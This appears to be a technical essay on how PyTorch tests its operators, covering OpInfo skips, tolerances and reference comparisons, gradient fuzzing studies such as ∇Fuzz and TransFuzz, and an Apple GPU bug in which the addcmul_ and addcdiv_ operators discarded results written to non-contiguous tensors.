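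PyTorch generates two variant tests for `linalg.cross` even though the operator has none of these other forms. Both tests run it and pass without comparing any results, so the number of passing tests is a poor measure of coverage.

test_out gives the operator a tensor to hold the result. It first fills this tensor with NaN, so a kernel that adds to the old contents or leaves an element unwritten gives a visibly wrong result. It then repeats the comparison with a non-contiguous tensor and with an empty one. The operator must raise an error if the tensor is on the wrong device, or if it holds integers and the result is fractional.

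All of these tests except the two with references compare an operator with itself. Suppose linalg.cross returned b × a instead of a × b, which reverses the sign of every result. The results would still agree for contiguous and non-contiguous inputs, and the caller's tensor would receive the same wrong numbers. PyTorch's backward formula for the cross product also calls linalg.cross, so the gradient would change sign too and gradcheck would pass. A comparison with NumPy would fail on the first sample.

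### Which references run

The reference field is optional. The entry for linalg.det, which computes determinants, has no NumPy reference, and neither do the entries for eigenvalues or the Cholesky factorisation. For these operators, checking the forward result relies on Python references where they exist, hand-written tests, and a slow comparison between CPU and GPU.

Even an operator with a NumPy reference may not be compared against it. In PyTorch 2.6, test_numpy_ref skips every operator on a CPU. The test begins with several conditions for skipping: PyTorch is running the tests through its compiler, the operator is one of two signal-processing functions, the dtype is float64, and the device is a GPU or a CPU. The code has no brackets around the two device checks, and Python evaluates "and" before "or", so running on a CPU is enough to skip the test.

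This is probably an accident. A comment above the test mentions a problem with CPUs on Windows, but the code doesn't check for Windows. Brackets around the two device conditions would restore the comparison for all operators except those two.

The effect is larger because another test relies on this one. The slow comparison between CPU and GPU skips operators with a NumPy reference, on the assumption that PyTorch already compares both devices with NumPy. For linalg.cross in version 2.6, the general tests therefore compare the GPU kernel with NumPy but don't compare the CPU kernel with either NumPy or the GPU. Elementwise operators, reductions such as sums, and Fourier transforms avoid this problem because they have NumPy comparisons in separate files.

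Operators with a Python reference still get that comparison on a CPU. But test_python_ref exists mainly to check the reference, and outside float64 it can pass even when the operator is inaccurate. If the two float32 results differ too much, the test reruns the operator in float64 and measures how far each float32 result is from the float64 result. It passes if the reference's result is at least as close as the operator's.

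Suppose the float64 result is 2, and in float32 the reference gives 2.001 and the operator gives 2.5. The test passes and prints a warning that the reference was more accurate. If the operator gave 2.001 and the reference 2.5, the test would fail. An error in a float32, float16 or bfloat16 kernel can therefore produce only a warning, when a reader of the test's name would expect a failure. Also requiring the operator to be within a tolerance of the float64 result would catch such errors. In float64, and for integers, any mismatch beyond the tolerance fails the test immediately.

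### Small tensors of ordinary numbers

The sample inputs are small because many tests use them, and some of those tests are slow. Four constants set most of the sizes: L = 20, M = 10, S = 5 and XS = 3. Some templates use only the first sample. An entry can also define reference inputs, a larger set for the few tests fast enough to use it. If it doesn't, those tests use the ordinary samples.

| operator | largest sample input | largest reference input |
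|---|---|---|
| sum and other reductions, by default | 3×5 (15 numbers) | the same |
| linalg.cross | 5×3×5 (75) | the same |
| linalg.det | three 5×5 matrices (75) | the same |
| multiplication of two tensors, element by element | 5×10×5 (250) | 1029×917 (943,593) |
| exp | 20 | 1024×1024 (1,048,576) |

A sum of 15 numbers accumulates little rounding error and is too small for a GPU to divide among thousands of parallel lanes. The reductions also have their own tests, which can use longer tensors. Matrix products have a similar problem. As Cankaya explained, GPU libraries choose a program partly by the shapes of the matrices, so a test with 5×5 matrices checks only the program the library uses for matrices that small.

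The operator linalg.pinv computes a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix doesn't have one. According to a comment in PyTorch's file, an older backward method for it failed only on matrices of size 30 or more. Samples built from the usual constants would all have passed, so the operator's samples include 50×50 matrices, even though they make the test slower.

Most samples get their values from the helper make_tensor, in PyTorch's *_creation.py*. It draws floating-point numbers and signed integers from −9 to 9, and unsigned integers from 0 to 9. For a non-contiguous tensor, it draws twice as many numbers and keeps every other one, starting with the second. A kernel that ignores the gaps or the starting position reads the wrong numbers.

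For linalg.cross, this range means that no element of the result can exceed 9·9 + 9·9 = 162 in magnitude. Float16 can represent numbers up to 65,504, so these samples cannot cause an overflow in that format. Values very near zero are also rare, with about a 2 percent chance that at least one of the 198 numbers in the three samples is within 0.001 of zero.

PyTorch automatically generates far harder reference inputs for elementwise operators, including signed zeros, values just above and below π, infinities and NaN. The inputs also include values up to 1e20, unless the operator can't handle large numbers. PyTorch repeats many of these cases with non-contiguous tensors and adds tensors with unusual strides, including some whose elements share memory. The developers consider these tests thorough enough that an elementwise operator usually needs no others.

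Matrix multiplication, convolution and attention do most of the arithmetic in a large neural network, but they don't receive this set automatically because they aren't elementwise. A developer can give any entry its own function for reference inputs, and the note in the registry's source strongly encourages this. For linalg.cross, a few vectors with elements near 1e20, one long tensor and some exact zeros would cover much of what the three samples miss.

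Developers sometimes narrow an operator's sample inputs so that gradcheck passes. The operator householder_product multiplies a series of reflections, and its Jacobian has very large entries when the inputs are large. With values from −9 to 9, the finite differences were too inaccurate for gradcheck to pass, so the developers reduced the range to between −2 and 2 for most samples. This is reasonable, but the narrower range also applies to tests that don't use finite differences. Separate reference inputs would let a forward comparison use the wider range.

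### Skips and expected failures

An entry can change how particular tests treat its operator. Each such instruction can specify a test class, a test, a device and a list of dtypes, and any field it omits matches everything. For example, a skip that specifies only the class TestBwdGradients removes all the backward gradient tests for that operator, on every device and in every dtype.

The names must match exactly, so a skip can also be narrow. The skip in the linalg.cross entry specifies both a class, TestCommon, and a test, test_numpy_ref_mps, so it removes only the comparison with NumPy on Apple GPUs.

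A skipped test doesn't run, whereas a test marked as an expected failure runs and must fail. If it passes, Python's test framework reports an unexpected success, and the whole run fails until somebody removes the mark.

Linalg.det has a second entry for singular matrices, whose determinant is zero, and it contains both kinds of mark:

| test | where | mark | reason in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
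| first derivatives | float64, CPUs on macOS | skip | gradients are incorrect |
| second derivatives | complex128 | expected failure | both sets appear to be incorrect |
| first derivatives | complex formats, AMD GPUs | skip | results vary between runs |
| contiguous and non-contiguous inputs | everywhere | skip | the backward pass may give different results |

If someone corrects the second derivatives for complex numbers, the test passes, which makes the run fail until the developer removes the expected-failure mark. The test can then catch later errors in the corrected code. If a library update corrects the first derivatives on macOS, the skip stays, and a later change could break the gradient again without any test failing.

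An expected failure also has to be narrow. If it covered ten combinations of device and dtype and the operator passed in one of them, that pass would make the run fail. But a skip can be far too broad without causing any failure. When a contributor adds a skip for a test that fails every time, a reviewer can ask for an expected failure instead, limited to the dtype and device that need it.

But an expected failure accepts any failure. If a gradient is wrong by 1 percent and a change makes it wrong by 50 percent, or makes the operator raise an error, the test still fails and the run still succeeds. The mark also covers all the samples together. The entry for singular matrices generates 30 samples, so if one already fails, a change can break the other 29 and the run will still succeed.

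Developers can limit this by giving the troublesome samples their own entry, as they did for singular matrices and for linalg.norm, so that the ordinary samples run without the mark. Another test could record the size of the known error and fail if it grows.

A test that fails only some of the time can't be marked as an expected failure, because every pass would stop the run, so the entry skips these tests on AMD GPUs. Running them on a fixed set of matrices, or with a tolerance based on the measured variation, would still catch some numerical changes.

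Some marks are outside the operator's entry, so a reviewer who reads only the entry would not see them. For example, test_ops.py lists 96 expected failures for a single test, including one for linalg.cross. That test checks error handling rather than numerical results, specifically whether two devices both reject an output tensor of the wrong dtype.

When an operator really lacks a feature, declaring that in the entry is better than either mark, provided that a test checks the declaration. PyTorch's *Add supported backward_dtype to OpInfo* replaced skips of backward tests with a list of the dtypes that the backward pass supports, but left a check of the unsupported dtypes for later. In version 2.6, test_dtypes tries every dtype and fails if one works but is missing from the list, or is on the list but never works. A contributor therefore can't avoid the bfloat16 tests by removing bfloat16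 from an entry while the kernel still accepts it.

### Wider tolerances

An entry can also override the tolerances for a dtype. The entry for householder_product sets both atol and rtol to 0.001 for complex64, where the defaults are 0.00001 and 0.0000013. For a result near 10, this raises the allowed difference from 0.000023 to 0.011, nearly 500 times as much. The override isn't restricted to a particular test, so it applies to every generated complex64 test that uses the ordinary comparison.

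Gradcheck also runs in fast mode for this operator, and the operator's entry skips one test of second derivatives because the result varies between runs. Each of these exceptions may have a good reason. But because of them and the narrower samples, the tests will probably catch smaller errors in linalg.cross than in householder_product, even though both have entries and pass.

A reviewer can judge a wider tolerance by asking for the measured error. If the largest difference over many random inputs is 0.00005, a tolerance of 0.0001 leaves room for variation, but 0.001 needs another explanation. It also helps to restrict the override to the test that needs it.

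If a tester compares a bfloat16 result directly with a float32 reference, PyTorch uses the larger of the two default tolerances, which is the bfloat16 one. The more accurate reference therefore makes the test stricter only if the tester also sets a smaller tolerance.

### Slow jobs and selected tests

PyTorch doesn't run every test on every proposed change. Developers can mark a test as slow, and ordinary runs then skip it unless a setting includes it. The test that compares CPU and GPU results is marked slow. It uses one dtype per operator and absolute and relative tolerances of 0.001, because the developers didn't want the periodic jobs to fail often.

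The scheduled job that runs gradcheck in slow mode skips several test files that don't use gradcheck, to keep the job from timing out.

The test runner, run_test.py, can also select the tests that a pull request is likely to affect. It also splits tests across several machines (sharding), which doesn't reduce coverage as long as every shard finishes.

Choosing which tests to run is harder when a change affects shared code. The relevant tests are easy to find if a contributor edits the kernel for linalg.cross, but if dozens of operators use an edited summing routine, a selector may not link all of them to the changed file. If a later job runs the omitted tests, it will catch the error only after the change has been merged, and someone will have to work out which of several changes caused it.

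A reviewer can ask for the full set of tests, including the slow ones, before accepting a numerical change to shared code. A contributor who changes a single operator can run all its tests in a file locally by filtering for the operator's name.

### When a pull request edits both the operator and its entry

The OpInfo entries are in the same repository as the operators, so a contributor can add a feature and its tests together. A contributor can also change a kernel and relax its tests in one pull request. This is often legitimate, because a faster kernel may add numbers in a different order and need a slightly wider tolerance.

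A reviewer can separate the two edits by running the old tests on the new code. If they pass, the contributor didn't need to relax anything. If some fail, those failures show which differences the new entry would allow, and the contributor can explain each one. When the pull request adds a test for a bug, the reviewer can also run the new test on the old code, where it should fail.

Some edits to an entry deserve particular attention because they can reduce coverage without making any test fail:

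- a skip, which may also appear in the field for general decorators or in a list outside the entry
- a smaller set of samples, or a narrower range of values
- a new function that processes the output before gradcheck sees it
- a wider tolerance, or one that applies to more tests than it needs to
- a changed reference, especially one that now calls the code under test

The reference matters most, because the test still passes if a contributor changes the reference in the same way as the operator. A published formula, a hand calculation for one small input, or an unrelated library's result can show which version of the function is right. For linalg.cross, (1, 0, 0) × (0, 1, 0) must be (0, 0, 1), regardless of what the OpInfo entry contains.

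Another easy check is to compare the test reports from before and after the change. Passes, skips and expected failures should have separate totals, because a test that moves from passed to skipped doesn't make the run fail. This comparison would have shown the NumPy tests disappearing on CPUs.

These checks don't depend on why someone relaxed a test, so they work equally well for honest mistakes and deliberate changes. They don't help if the old tests never covered the changed behaviour, such as a bfloat16 kernel whose results no template compares. In that case the pull request can leave the entry unchanged, and the reviewer has to ask for a new test.

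## Fuzzing experiments: errors that appear only for some inputs

An operator can pass all its OpInfo tests and still give wrong results for inputs unlike any of its samples. A fuzzer looks for such inputs by generating many inputs, running the software on each one, and reporting any result that breaks a given rule. The rule matters as much as the inputs, because a fuzzer that reports only crashes can't find a wrong gradient.

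Yang, Tu and colleagues presented ∇Fuzz, the first fuzzer aimed specifically at gradients, in *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries* (2023). They tested PyTorch 1.11 and three other libraries, and reported their PyTorch bugs in 2022, so the individual bugs are now mainly of historical interest. The experiment is still informative because ∇Fuzz used PyTorch's own gradcheck on inputs that PyTorch's developers hadn't chosen.

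### How ∇Fuzz worked

∇Fuzz got its inputs from an older fuzzer, FreeFuzz. FreeFuzz runs existing code, including documentation examples, the library's own tests and complete models, and records the arguments each function receives. It then varies the recorded tensors and settings. Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 variants per function and covered 1,071 of the 1,592 functions they counted in PyTorch.

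For each input, ∇Fuzz took these steps:

1. It ran the function ten times without computing gradients. If the outputs differed, it classed the function as random and stopped.
2. It ran the function in reverse mode and in forward mode, and checked that both gave the same output as before.
3. It compared the gradients from reverse mode, forward mode and finite differences.
4. It treated the gradient as a new function and repeated the steps, which tested second derivatives.

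Comparing reverse mode with forward mode can miss a mistake that appears in both sets of formulas. Finite differences can reveal such a mistake, but ∇Fuzz used them only for high-precision inputs such as float64.

### Filtering false alarms

Gradients computed in different ways can disagree even when there is no bug, and 61.9 percent of ∇Fuzz's gradient reports for PyTorch were false alarms before filtering. Many came from kinks, where the slope changes abruptly, as in |x| at 0. To filter these out, ∇Fuzz picked five random points within 0.0001 of the input and computed the output and the numerical slope at each. It discarded the report if any of these values differed from those at the input. It used numerical slopes because a faulty backward formula could make a smooth function look as if it had a kink.

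A separate filter discarded calls whose input and output had different precision. Suppose a function converts a float64 input of 16 to float16 and returns it. Float16 numbers just above 16 are about 0.016 apart, so adding 0.0001 to the input leaves the output at 16. The numerical slope is then 0, although the true slope is 1.

The precision filter alone reduced the false-alarm rate for PyTorch to 57.3 percent, the kink filter alone to 25.5 percent, and both together to 21.2 percent. Across all four libraries, the two filters cut the rate from 66.7 to 22.4 percent. Yang and colleagues checked the reports by hand and found that the filters had removed no real bugs. If they had sampled points up to 0.001 away, ten times as far as they did, they would have missed two real bugs in PyTorch.

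The filters can also hide real errors. If a forward kernel is wrong only in a very narrow range of inputs, its output jumps there, and the kink filter may discard the report. Comparing the output with NumPy's would avoid this because it doesn't use slopes. Calls that change precision need a separate comparison with a more precise calculation.

### What it found in PyTorch

∇Fuzz detected 80 bugs in PyTorch. The developers confirmed 77 of them, 62 of which they hadn't known about, and rejected three. They had fixed 19 by the time of the paper. The confirmed bugs were in these parts of the library:

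| location of the error | confirmed bugs |
|---|---|
| reverse mode only | 33 |
| both reverse and forward mode | 22 |
| forward mode only | 9 |
| the function itself, without differentiation | 11 |
| the numerical-gradient code | 2 |

Some of these errors were not silent. For example, the loss function KLDivLoss crashed in the backward pass when its two inputs had certain mismatched shapes.

In May and June 2022, while Yang and colleagues were reporting the bugs they had found, PyTorch's issue tracker had 78 high-priority bugs. Eleven of them concerned differentiation, and ∇Fuzz found six of those. The paper gives ∇Fuzz's share as 58.3 percent because it also counts JAX, Google's numerical library, where ∇Fuzz found the only urgent differentiation bug. The share would probably be lower in other months, since two months is a short period and these coincided with the first use of a new tool.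 Still, PyTorch's tests had missed several gradient errors that its developers considered serious.

One of the six was in rrelu, which returns positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a random slope between two bounds. With bounds of −2.9 and −2.7, reverse mode gave a gradient of 0 instead of 1 for positive inputs, so a network would learn nothing through them. The developers called it a massive bug and fixed it immediately. PyTorch's default bounds are 1/8 and 1/3, so a test that used the defaults would not have included negative slopes.

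### Why ordinary samples missed these errors

The `trace` operator sums the diagonal of a matrix. Its gradient should be 1 at each diagonal position and 0 everywhere else. For a matrix with four rows and two columns, the gradient should therefore contain two 1s, but reverse mode gave three 1s.

A simple mistake would explain this result. When PyTorch stores a 4×2 matrix row by row, its diagonal elements are in slots 0 and 3. A formula that starts at slot 0 and writes a 1 to every third slot until the end of the matrix also fills slot 6, which is the first element of the last row. In a square matrix of any size, the same method, with a step of one more than the number of columns, ends exactly at the last diagonal element and gives the right answer. It fails only if the matrix has at least two more rows than columns. One 4×2 sample would therefore have exposed a mistake that a thousand square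 samples would have missed, whatever numbers they contained.

The operator hardshrink returns its input if the input's magnitude exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0, it returns every input unchanged, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At an input of 0, however, reverse and forward mode both gave a slope of 0, and only finite differences revealed the error. The error appears only when the threshold and the input are both 0, and random values between −9 and 9 almost never include an exact zero.

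Gradcheck can detect both errors, since ∇Fuzz used it for its numerical comparison. PyTorch's test suite missed them because it either never ran gradcheck on such inputs or skipped the tests that did. Adding a tall matrix to the samples for trace, and a zero threshold with a zero input to those for hardshrink, would cover both cases.

### How many samples a rare error needs

Suppose an error affects a fraction p of the inputs that a test might draw. One random sample misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent samples all miss it with probability

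(1 − p)ⁿ

If an error affects one input in 10,000, p = 0.0001, and 100 samples miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99. The table gives this probability for different values of p.

| fraction affected | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | almost 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.97 |

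If an error appears for a fraction p of inputs, a tester needs about 3/p samples for a 95 percent chance of catching it, which is 30,000 samples for p = 0.0001. The 1,000 variants that ∇Fuzz tried per function would miss such an error nine times out of ten. But a training run that evaluates a billion such inputs would hit the error about 100,000 times.

The number of samples a test provides depends on the kind of error. A tensor with a million random elements provides a million samples if a kernel for exp is wrong for certain single numbers, but only one if the kernel is wrong for certain shapes. Repeated runs add no new samples if they start from the same random seed, because they draw the same numbers.

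The formula is a reasonable first estimate for accidental errors, since the person who made the mistake wasn't trying to avoid the samples. It is somewhat optimistic, because developers have already fixed most of the errors that their samples trigger. The remaining errors are more often like the one in trace, which tests on square matrices can never reveal.

The estimate can be badly wrong when someone who has read the tests changes the code deliberately. If the change affects only inputs that the tests never generate, p is zero for those tests, even if users supply such inputs every day. Drawing more samples in the same way would not help, so a tester has to choose inputs differently or examine the code itself.

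### Searching the code for conditions

A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a condition. Coverage tools record which branches the tests run. If a kernel has a separate branch for some inputs and no test reaches it, the coverage report lists that branch as never run, however rare the inputs are. A reviewer can then ask what the branch is for.

A fuzzer can also use this information to choose its next inputs. Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, had a language model write a small program for each of 1,151 PyTorch functions. Each program converts a string of bytes into arguments for its function. The fuzzer changes some of the bytes and runs the function. If the new input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. It can therefore meet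 several conditions one at a time, whereas a purely random input has to meet all of them at once. The bugs it found include a crash in fmod, which computes remainders, for a specific large negative number.

Branch coverage shows that code ran, but not that its result was correct. A formula like the one described for trace has no separate branch for tall matrices, so a square sample would run every line of it. Qin and colleagues measured coverage on machines without GPUs, so their figures exclude GPU kernels.

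Testers therefore also need to choose boundary values, such as empty tensors, dimensions of size 1, exact zeros, and the largest and smallest numbers in each dtype. *Checker Bug Detection and Repair in Deep Learning Libraries* (Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues, 2024) examined 527 bugs in the code that validates inputs in PyTorch and TensorFlow. It attributed 237 to edge cases and another 33 to values at the limits of an allowed range. Of the 221 PyTorch bugs, 88 caused unexpected behaviour and 77 caused crashes, so checking only for crashes would have missed many of them. The study covers only validation bugs, so these shares may not hold for numerical errors in general.

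*GPU-Fuzz* (2026) applies the same idea to the settings of GPU operators. It reports 13 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, most of them memory errors that do not cause a crash. Tools that check each memory access can detect such errors even when the output looks normal.

Changing the random seed between scheduled runs gives a test new samples every day. The test should record each seed so that developers can reproduce a failure. A fixed seed is often better for pull requests, because a new seed may expose a failure unrelated to the contributor's change.

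A reviewer can also read the code for special cases that nobody has explained. Many have a good reason, such as a faster method for small matrices, and the contributor can usually support it with a timing measurement or a bug report. If a special case is only an optimisation, the general code should give nearly the same result, so the reviewer can run both on inputs that trigger the special case and compare the results. This works even if random sampling would never produce those inputs.

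### Do newer fuzzers find serious bugs?

Fuzzers now run far more inputs than ∇Fuzz did, but most still look mainly for crashes. Qin and colleagues ran their fuzzer for eight hours per function and reported 25 bugs to PyTorch's developers, who confirmed 20 and fixed seven. Eleven of the confirmed bugs were inconsistencies between CPU and GPU. Their comparison allowed an absolute difference of 0.001 plus a relative difference of 1 percent. For a float32 result of 1, this is nearly a thousand times PyTorch's default tolerance, so a kernel wrong by 1 percent would pass. The default tolerance would catch that error but also produce more false alarms. Each potential bug already took the researchers 10 to 30 minutes to examine.

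Bugs can also survive several rounds of fuzzing. *Your Fix Is My Exploit* (2025) reports ten bugs in PyTorch, and eight of them were already in version 1.12, which two earlier fuzzers had tested. Most of the bugs in that study came from missing input checks. A fuzzing run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that an operator is correct, especially if the fuzzer could not recognise a wrong number.

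*Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (Mu, Wang et al., 2025) studied fuzzers that alter whole neural networks and compare the results across libraries. Three such tools were run on 23 models, and none reported a numerical inconsistency. One tool reported 320 crashes, which manual inspection reduced to six distinct ones. Including bugs from the tools' original papers, the libraries' developers confirmed 13 as high priority. Developers often ignored the reports or gave them low priority because the altered networks were unlike anything users build. This makes sense for accidental bugs, but a security reviewer may rank the reports differently, since an unusual input could be what triggers a deliberate change.

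TransFuzz, described in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), is the most direct attempt to find bugs that don't cause crashes. It used language models to extract from 7,466 old PyTorch bug reports what triggered each bug and how to recognise it. It then used the models to write similar tests for functions that do similar jobs. If one function mishandled an empty tensor, for example, TransFuzz could try empty tensors on related functions. The whole run cost about $89 and produced nearly 36,000 test programs.

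TransFuzz found 31 bugs in PyTorch 2.6 and 2.7 that didn't cause crashes. Twenty-three were more than three years old, and comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of the 31. The total includes misleading messages and other faulty behaviour, so it is much larger than the number of wrong numerical results. Only one bug was a wrong gradient, in the activation function hardswish. Four were wrong outputs, and two of those came from functions that report whether a feature is available.

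Zhang and colleagues also ran five older fuzzers on PyTorch 2.6. Three each found one mismatch between CPU and GPU, and none of the five could check gradients. The test favoured TransFuzz because the researchers chose the target functions from those in which it had already found bugs. They didn't include ∇Fuzz, so the results don't show whether its three-way comparison would still find many wrong gradients. Fuzzers for compiled code, such as the one in *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025), look for different errors.

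About 29 percent of the silent bugs that TransFuzz reported were false alarms. In one case, the gradients of an attention function differed between eager mode and torch.compile. PyTorch's developers first labelled the report high priority, then decided after several rounds of discussion that the difference was an acceptable numerical effect of the compiler's optimisations. Computing the same gradients in float64 would show how far each result was from a more accurate one.

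## The Apple GPU bug that froze model weights: memory layout and cross-device comparison

Several of the fuzzers detected wrong results by comparing a GPU's output with the CPU's. PyTorch's own tests do the same for Apple's GPUs, which PyTorch supports through its MPS (Metal Performance Shaders) backend. A test runs an operator on both devices with the same inputs, so it needs no NumPy reference. In PyTorch 2.2.1, two MPS operators silently lost their results when they wrote to a non-contiguous tensor, which stopped part of a neural network from learning.

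### Comparing an Apple GPU with the CPU

The MPS test file copies the OpInfo registry and adds exceptions that apply only to Apple's GPUs. The tests take their sample inputs from the copied entries and compare outputs and gradients with those from the CPU. The exceptions are long lists of operators and dtypes, nearly all of them expected failures. Some apply to every Mac and others only to certain versions of macOS, because Apple ships part of the GPU code with the operating system.

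Comments in the lists explain many of the disagreements:

| operator | what differed | cause |
|---|---|---|
| pow | 9 to the power of 8 came out as 43,046,716 instead of 43,046,721 | Apple's GPU code in older versions of macOS |
| atan2 | one device didn't return NaN for a division by zero | the CPU |
| argsort | two equal elements came out in a different order | neither device, since both orders are valid |
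| exponential | the random numbers were different | neither device |

A mismatch therefore doesn't show which device is wrong, or whether either is. The CPU is only the default reference, so someone has to investigate.

Whether a test catches the error in pow depends on the dtype. Integers have to match exactly by default, so a difference of 5 fails the test in int64. In float32, the default tolerance for a number of that size is about 56, so the same difference would pass. Testing an operator on integers can therefore reveal errors that the floating-point tolerance hides, as long as both dtypes use the same code.

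PyTorch 2.6 still has separate lists for different versions of macOS. According to PyTorch (2024), a change in macOS around version 14.4 made some MPS operations silently return wrong values even though PyTorch itself hadn't changed, and developers had to adjust PyTorch to restore the earlier behaviour. Running the tests on one Mac checks PyTorch with only one version of Apple's code, so the tests need to run again after a system update.

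### An encoder that stopped learning

Simon was training a sparse autoencoder on a MacBook. This small network has an encoder, which turns each input into a set of mostly zero features, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from them. The network's error stopped falling far too early. Simon spent days changing the settings and rewriting the code before inspecting the weights. The decoder's weights were changing, but the encoder's were still exactly at their starting values.

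The optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights, was Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient g, called exp_avg, and a running average of its square, called exp_avg_sq. With the usual settings, each step computes

exp_avg ← 0.9·exp_avg + 0.1·g

exp_avg_sq ← 0.999·exp_avg_sq + 0.001·g²

weight ← weight − lr·exp_avg / (√exp_avg_sq + 0.00000001)

where lr is the learning rate. Both averages start at zero, so Adam also scales them up during the early steps. Simon compared the two halves of the network:

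| | encoder | decoder |
|---|---|---|
| largest gradient | 2,350,000 | 6,640,000 |
| share of gradients that were zero | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| largest exp_avg | 196,000 | 1,700,000 |
| largest exp_avg_sq | 0 | 118,000,000,000 (1.18e11) |
| shape | 1536×384 | 384×1536 |
| strides | 1 and 1536 | 1536 and 1 |
| weights after a step | unchanged | changed |

The zero in the encoder column can't be right. A single gradient of 2,350,000 should add 0.001·2,350,000², or about 5.5 billion, to exp_avg_sq.

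Plain gradient descent, which doesn't use these averages, updated the encoder correctly on the same GPU. Adam also worked after Simon switched to float64, but MPS doesn't support float64, so this also moved the network to the CPU. Adam worked there in float32 too, so the device rather than the precision had made the difference. Finally, Simon copied the encoder's weights into contiguous memory, and Adam began to update them on the GPU.

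### Results written to a temporary copy

The encoder was non-contiguous because Simon had initialised it as a copy of the transposed decoder. PyTorch's clone function keeps the layout of the tensor it copies, so the encoder had strides of 1 and 1536, whereas a contiguous tensor of its shape would have strides of 384 and 1. Adam creates its two averages with the same layout as the weights, so they were non-contiguous too.

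Adam updates these tensors with in-place operators, which overwrite an existing tensor and have names ending in an underscore. Simon tested each one on MPS with a non-contiguous target:

| operator | what Adam uses it for | target after the call |
|---|---|---|
| lerp_ | updating exp_avg | correct |
| mul_ | multiplying exp_avg_sq by 0.999 | correct |
| addcmul_ | adding 0.001·g² to exp_avg_sq | unchanged |
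| addcdiv_ | changing the weights | unchanged |

Simon repeated the test with non-zero starting values to check whether the operator had left the target unchanged or set it to zero. The values stayed the same, and the layout of the inputs made no difference. The calls took more than twice as long as with contiguous tensors, so the GPU was evidently doing some work.

The cause was PyTorch's Placeholder code, which prepares tensors for Apple's GPU software. That software originally required contiguous memory, so Placeholder made a contiguous copy of any non-contiguous tensor and passed that to the GPU. This works for an input, which the GPU only reads, but for an output, the GPU wrote the result to the copy, and PyTorch then discarded the copy. The code for mul_ avoided the problem by creating its own temporary tensor and copying the result back to the target. The code for addcmul_ and addcdiv_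 didn't copy the result back.

The failure of addcdiv_ also hid the failure of addcmul_. If only addcmul_ had failed, Adam would have divided by 0.00000001. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the largest exp_avg in the encoder, one weight would have changed by about 0.001·196,000 / 0.00000001, or 19.6 billion, and Simon would have noticed at once. Because addcdiv_ failed too, the encoder's weights didn't change. The decoder kept learning, so the problem looked like badly chosen settings.

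### Why gradcheck could not see it

Gradcheck tests derivatives, and the derivatives here were correct. The network's forward and backward passes used matrix multiplication, which handled non-contiguous weights properly on MPS. The error was in the optimizer step, which programs don't normally differentiate, so every operator in the network could have passed gradcheck even though the encoder's weights didn't change.

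Gradcheck could in principle detect the fault in addcmul_ itself. Suppose the target holds 5 and the call adds 0.1·2·3, giving a correct result of 5.6. The slope with respect to the factor 2 is 0.1·3 = 0.3. The faulty kernel would leave the target at 5 whatever the factors were, so finite differences would give a slope of 0 and gradcheck would fail. But the check would have to run on an Apple GPU with a non-contiguous target, and gradcheck's default settings need float64. A float64 test on the CPU would miss the fault because it would run a different kernel, which was correct.

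A tester could still run this check on MPS in float32 with a larger eps and a wider tolerance, since rounding error wouldn't turn a slope of 0.3 into 0. A simpler forward test would call addcmul_ with a non-contiguous target on both devices and compare the results.

### Which layout tests ran on MPS

PyTorch's optimizer tests already included non-contiguous weights, but they didn't always run on Apple's GPUs. An older version made these weights by taking every other number from a larger tensor, and didn't place them on an MPS device. A later version can run on MPS. It runs each optimizer for 20 steps on a small problem, once with contiguous weights and biases and once with non-contiguous ones, and checks that the error is lower at the end than at the start. With the faulty addcdiv_, neither the weights nor the biases would change in the non-contiguous case, so the error would stay the same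 and the test would fail.

PyTorch's developers knew about this failure. In version 2.6, *common_optimizers.py* skips the non-contiguous test case on MPS for Adam, AdamW, Adagrad and Adamax. A comment beside each skip attributes the failure to addcdiv and gives the number of a bug report. The report is titled "addcdiv computes incorrect results on MPS with noncontiguous tensors", according to a post in the forum thread *MPS working group*.

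It is unclear when the developers added the skips, or whether this test ran on Apple's GPUs before the 2.2.1 release. The MPS version of the test refers to a bug report with a higher number than the one about addcdiv, so the developers probably wrote it after somebody had found that problem. They may even have found the problem by moving the test to MPS.

Among the general OpInfo tests, the template test_noncontiguous_samples changes the layout of the inputs, but this bug depended on the layout of the output. The template test_out writes to a non-contiguous tensor, so it would probably have caught the bug if it ran for addcmul or addcdiv on MPS. It is also unclear whether it ran for them at the time.

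Developers had fixed both operators by version 2.4, but the skips were still there two releases later and would hide a new error of the same kind. If the developers had used expected failures instead, the fix would have prompted someone to remove them. Until the fix was ready, PyTorch could also have raised an error whenever one of these operators received a non-contiguous target on MPS. This would have interrupted some programs, but users would have known why.

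Even without the skips, the test would miss a partly frozen network. If the weights were non-contiguous and the biases contiguous, the biases would still update, the error would fall and the test would pass. Simon's network was in much the same state. Comparing every weight with the result of the same step on the CPU would catch this. PyTorch has a stricter test that compares two versions of each optimizer number by number, but it skips MPS because it uses float64. It also uses contiguous weights, so a version for Apple's GPUs would need both float32 and non-contiguous weights.

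### The fix, and the random-number operators

Simon fixed the operators by copying the approach used for mul_, then discovered that an Apple engineer had already made almost the same change in PyTorch 2.4. From macOS 15, Apple's software can also read and write non-contiguous tensors directly. On older combinations of PyTorch and macOS, users can avoid the bug by making the weights contiguous before creating the optimizer.

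While testing the correction, Simon found the same fault in operators that fill a tensor with random numbers: normal_, uniform_, exponential_, random_ and bernoulli_. In PyTorch 2.10, these operators still left non-contiguous tensors unchanged on macOS versions before 15. For example, a transposed 10×10 tensor of zeros still contained only zeros after a call to normal_. A program that used these operators to initialise non-contiguous weights there would start with whatever values the tensor already held.

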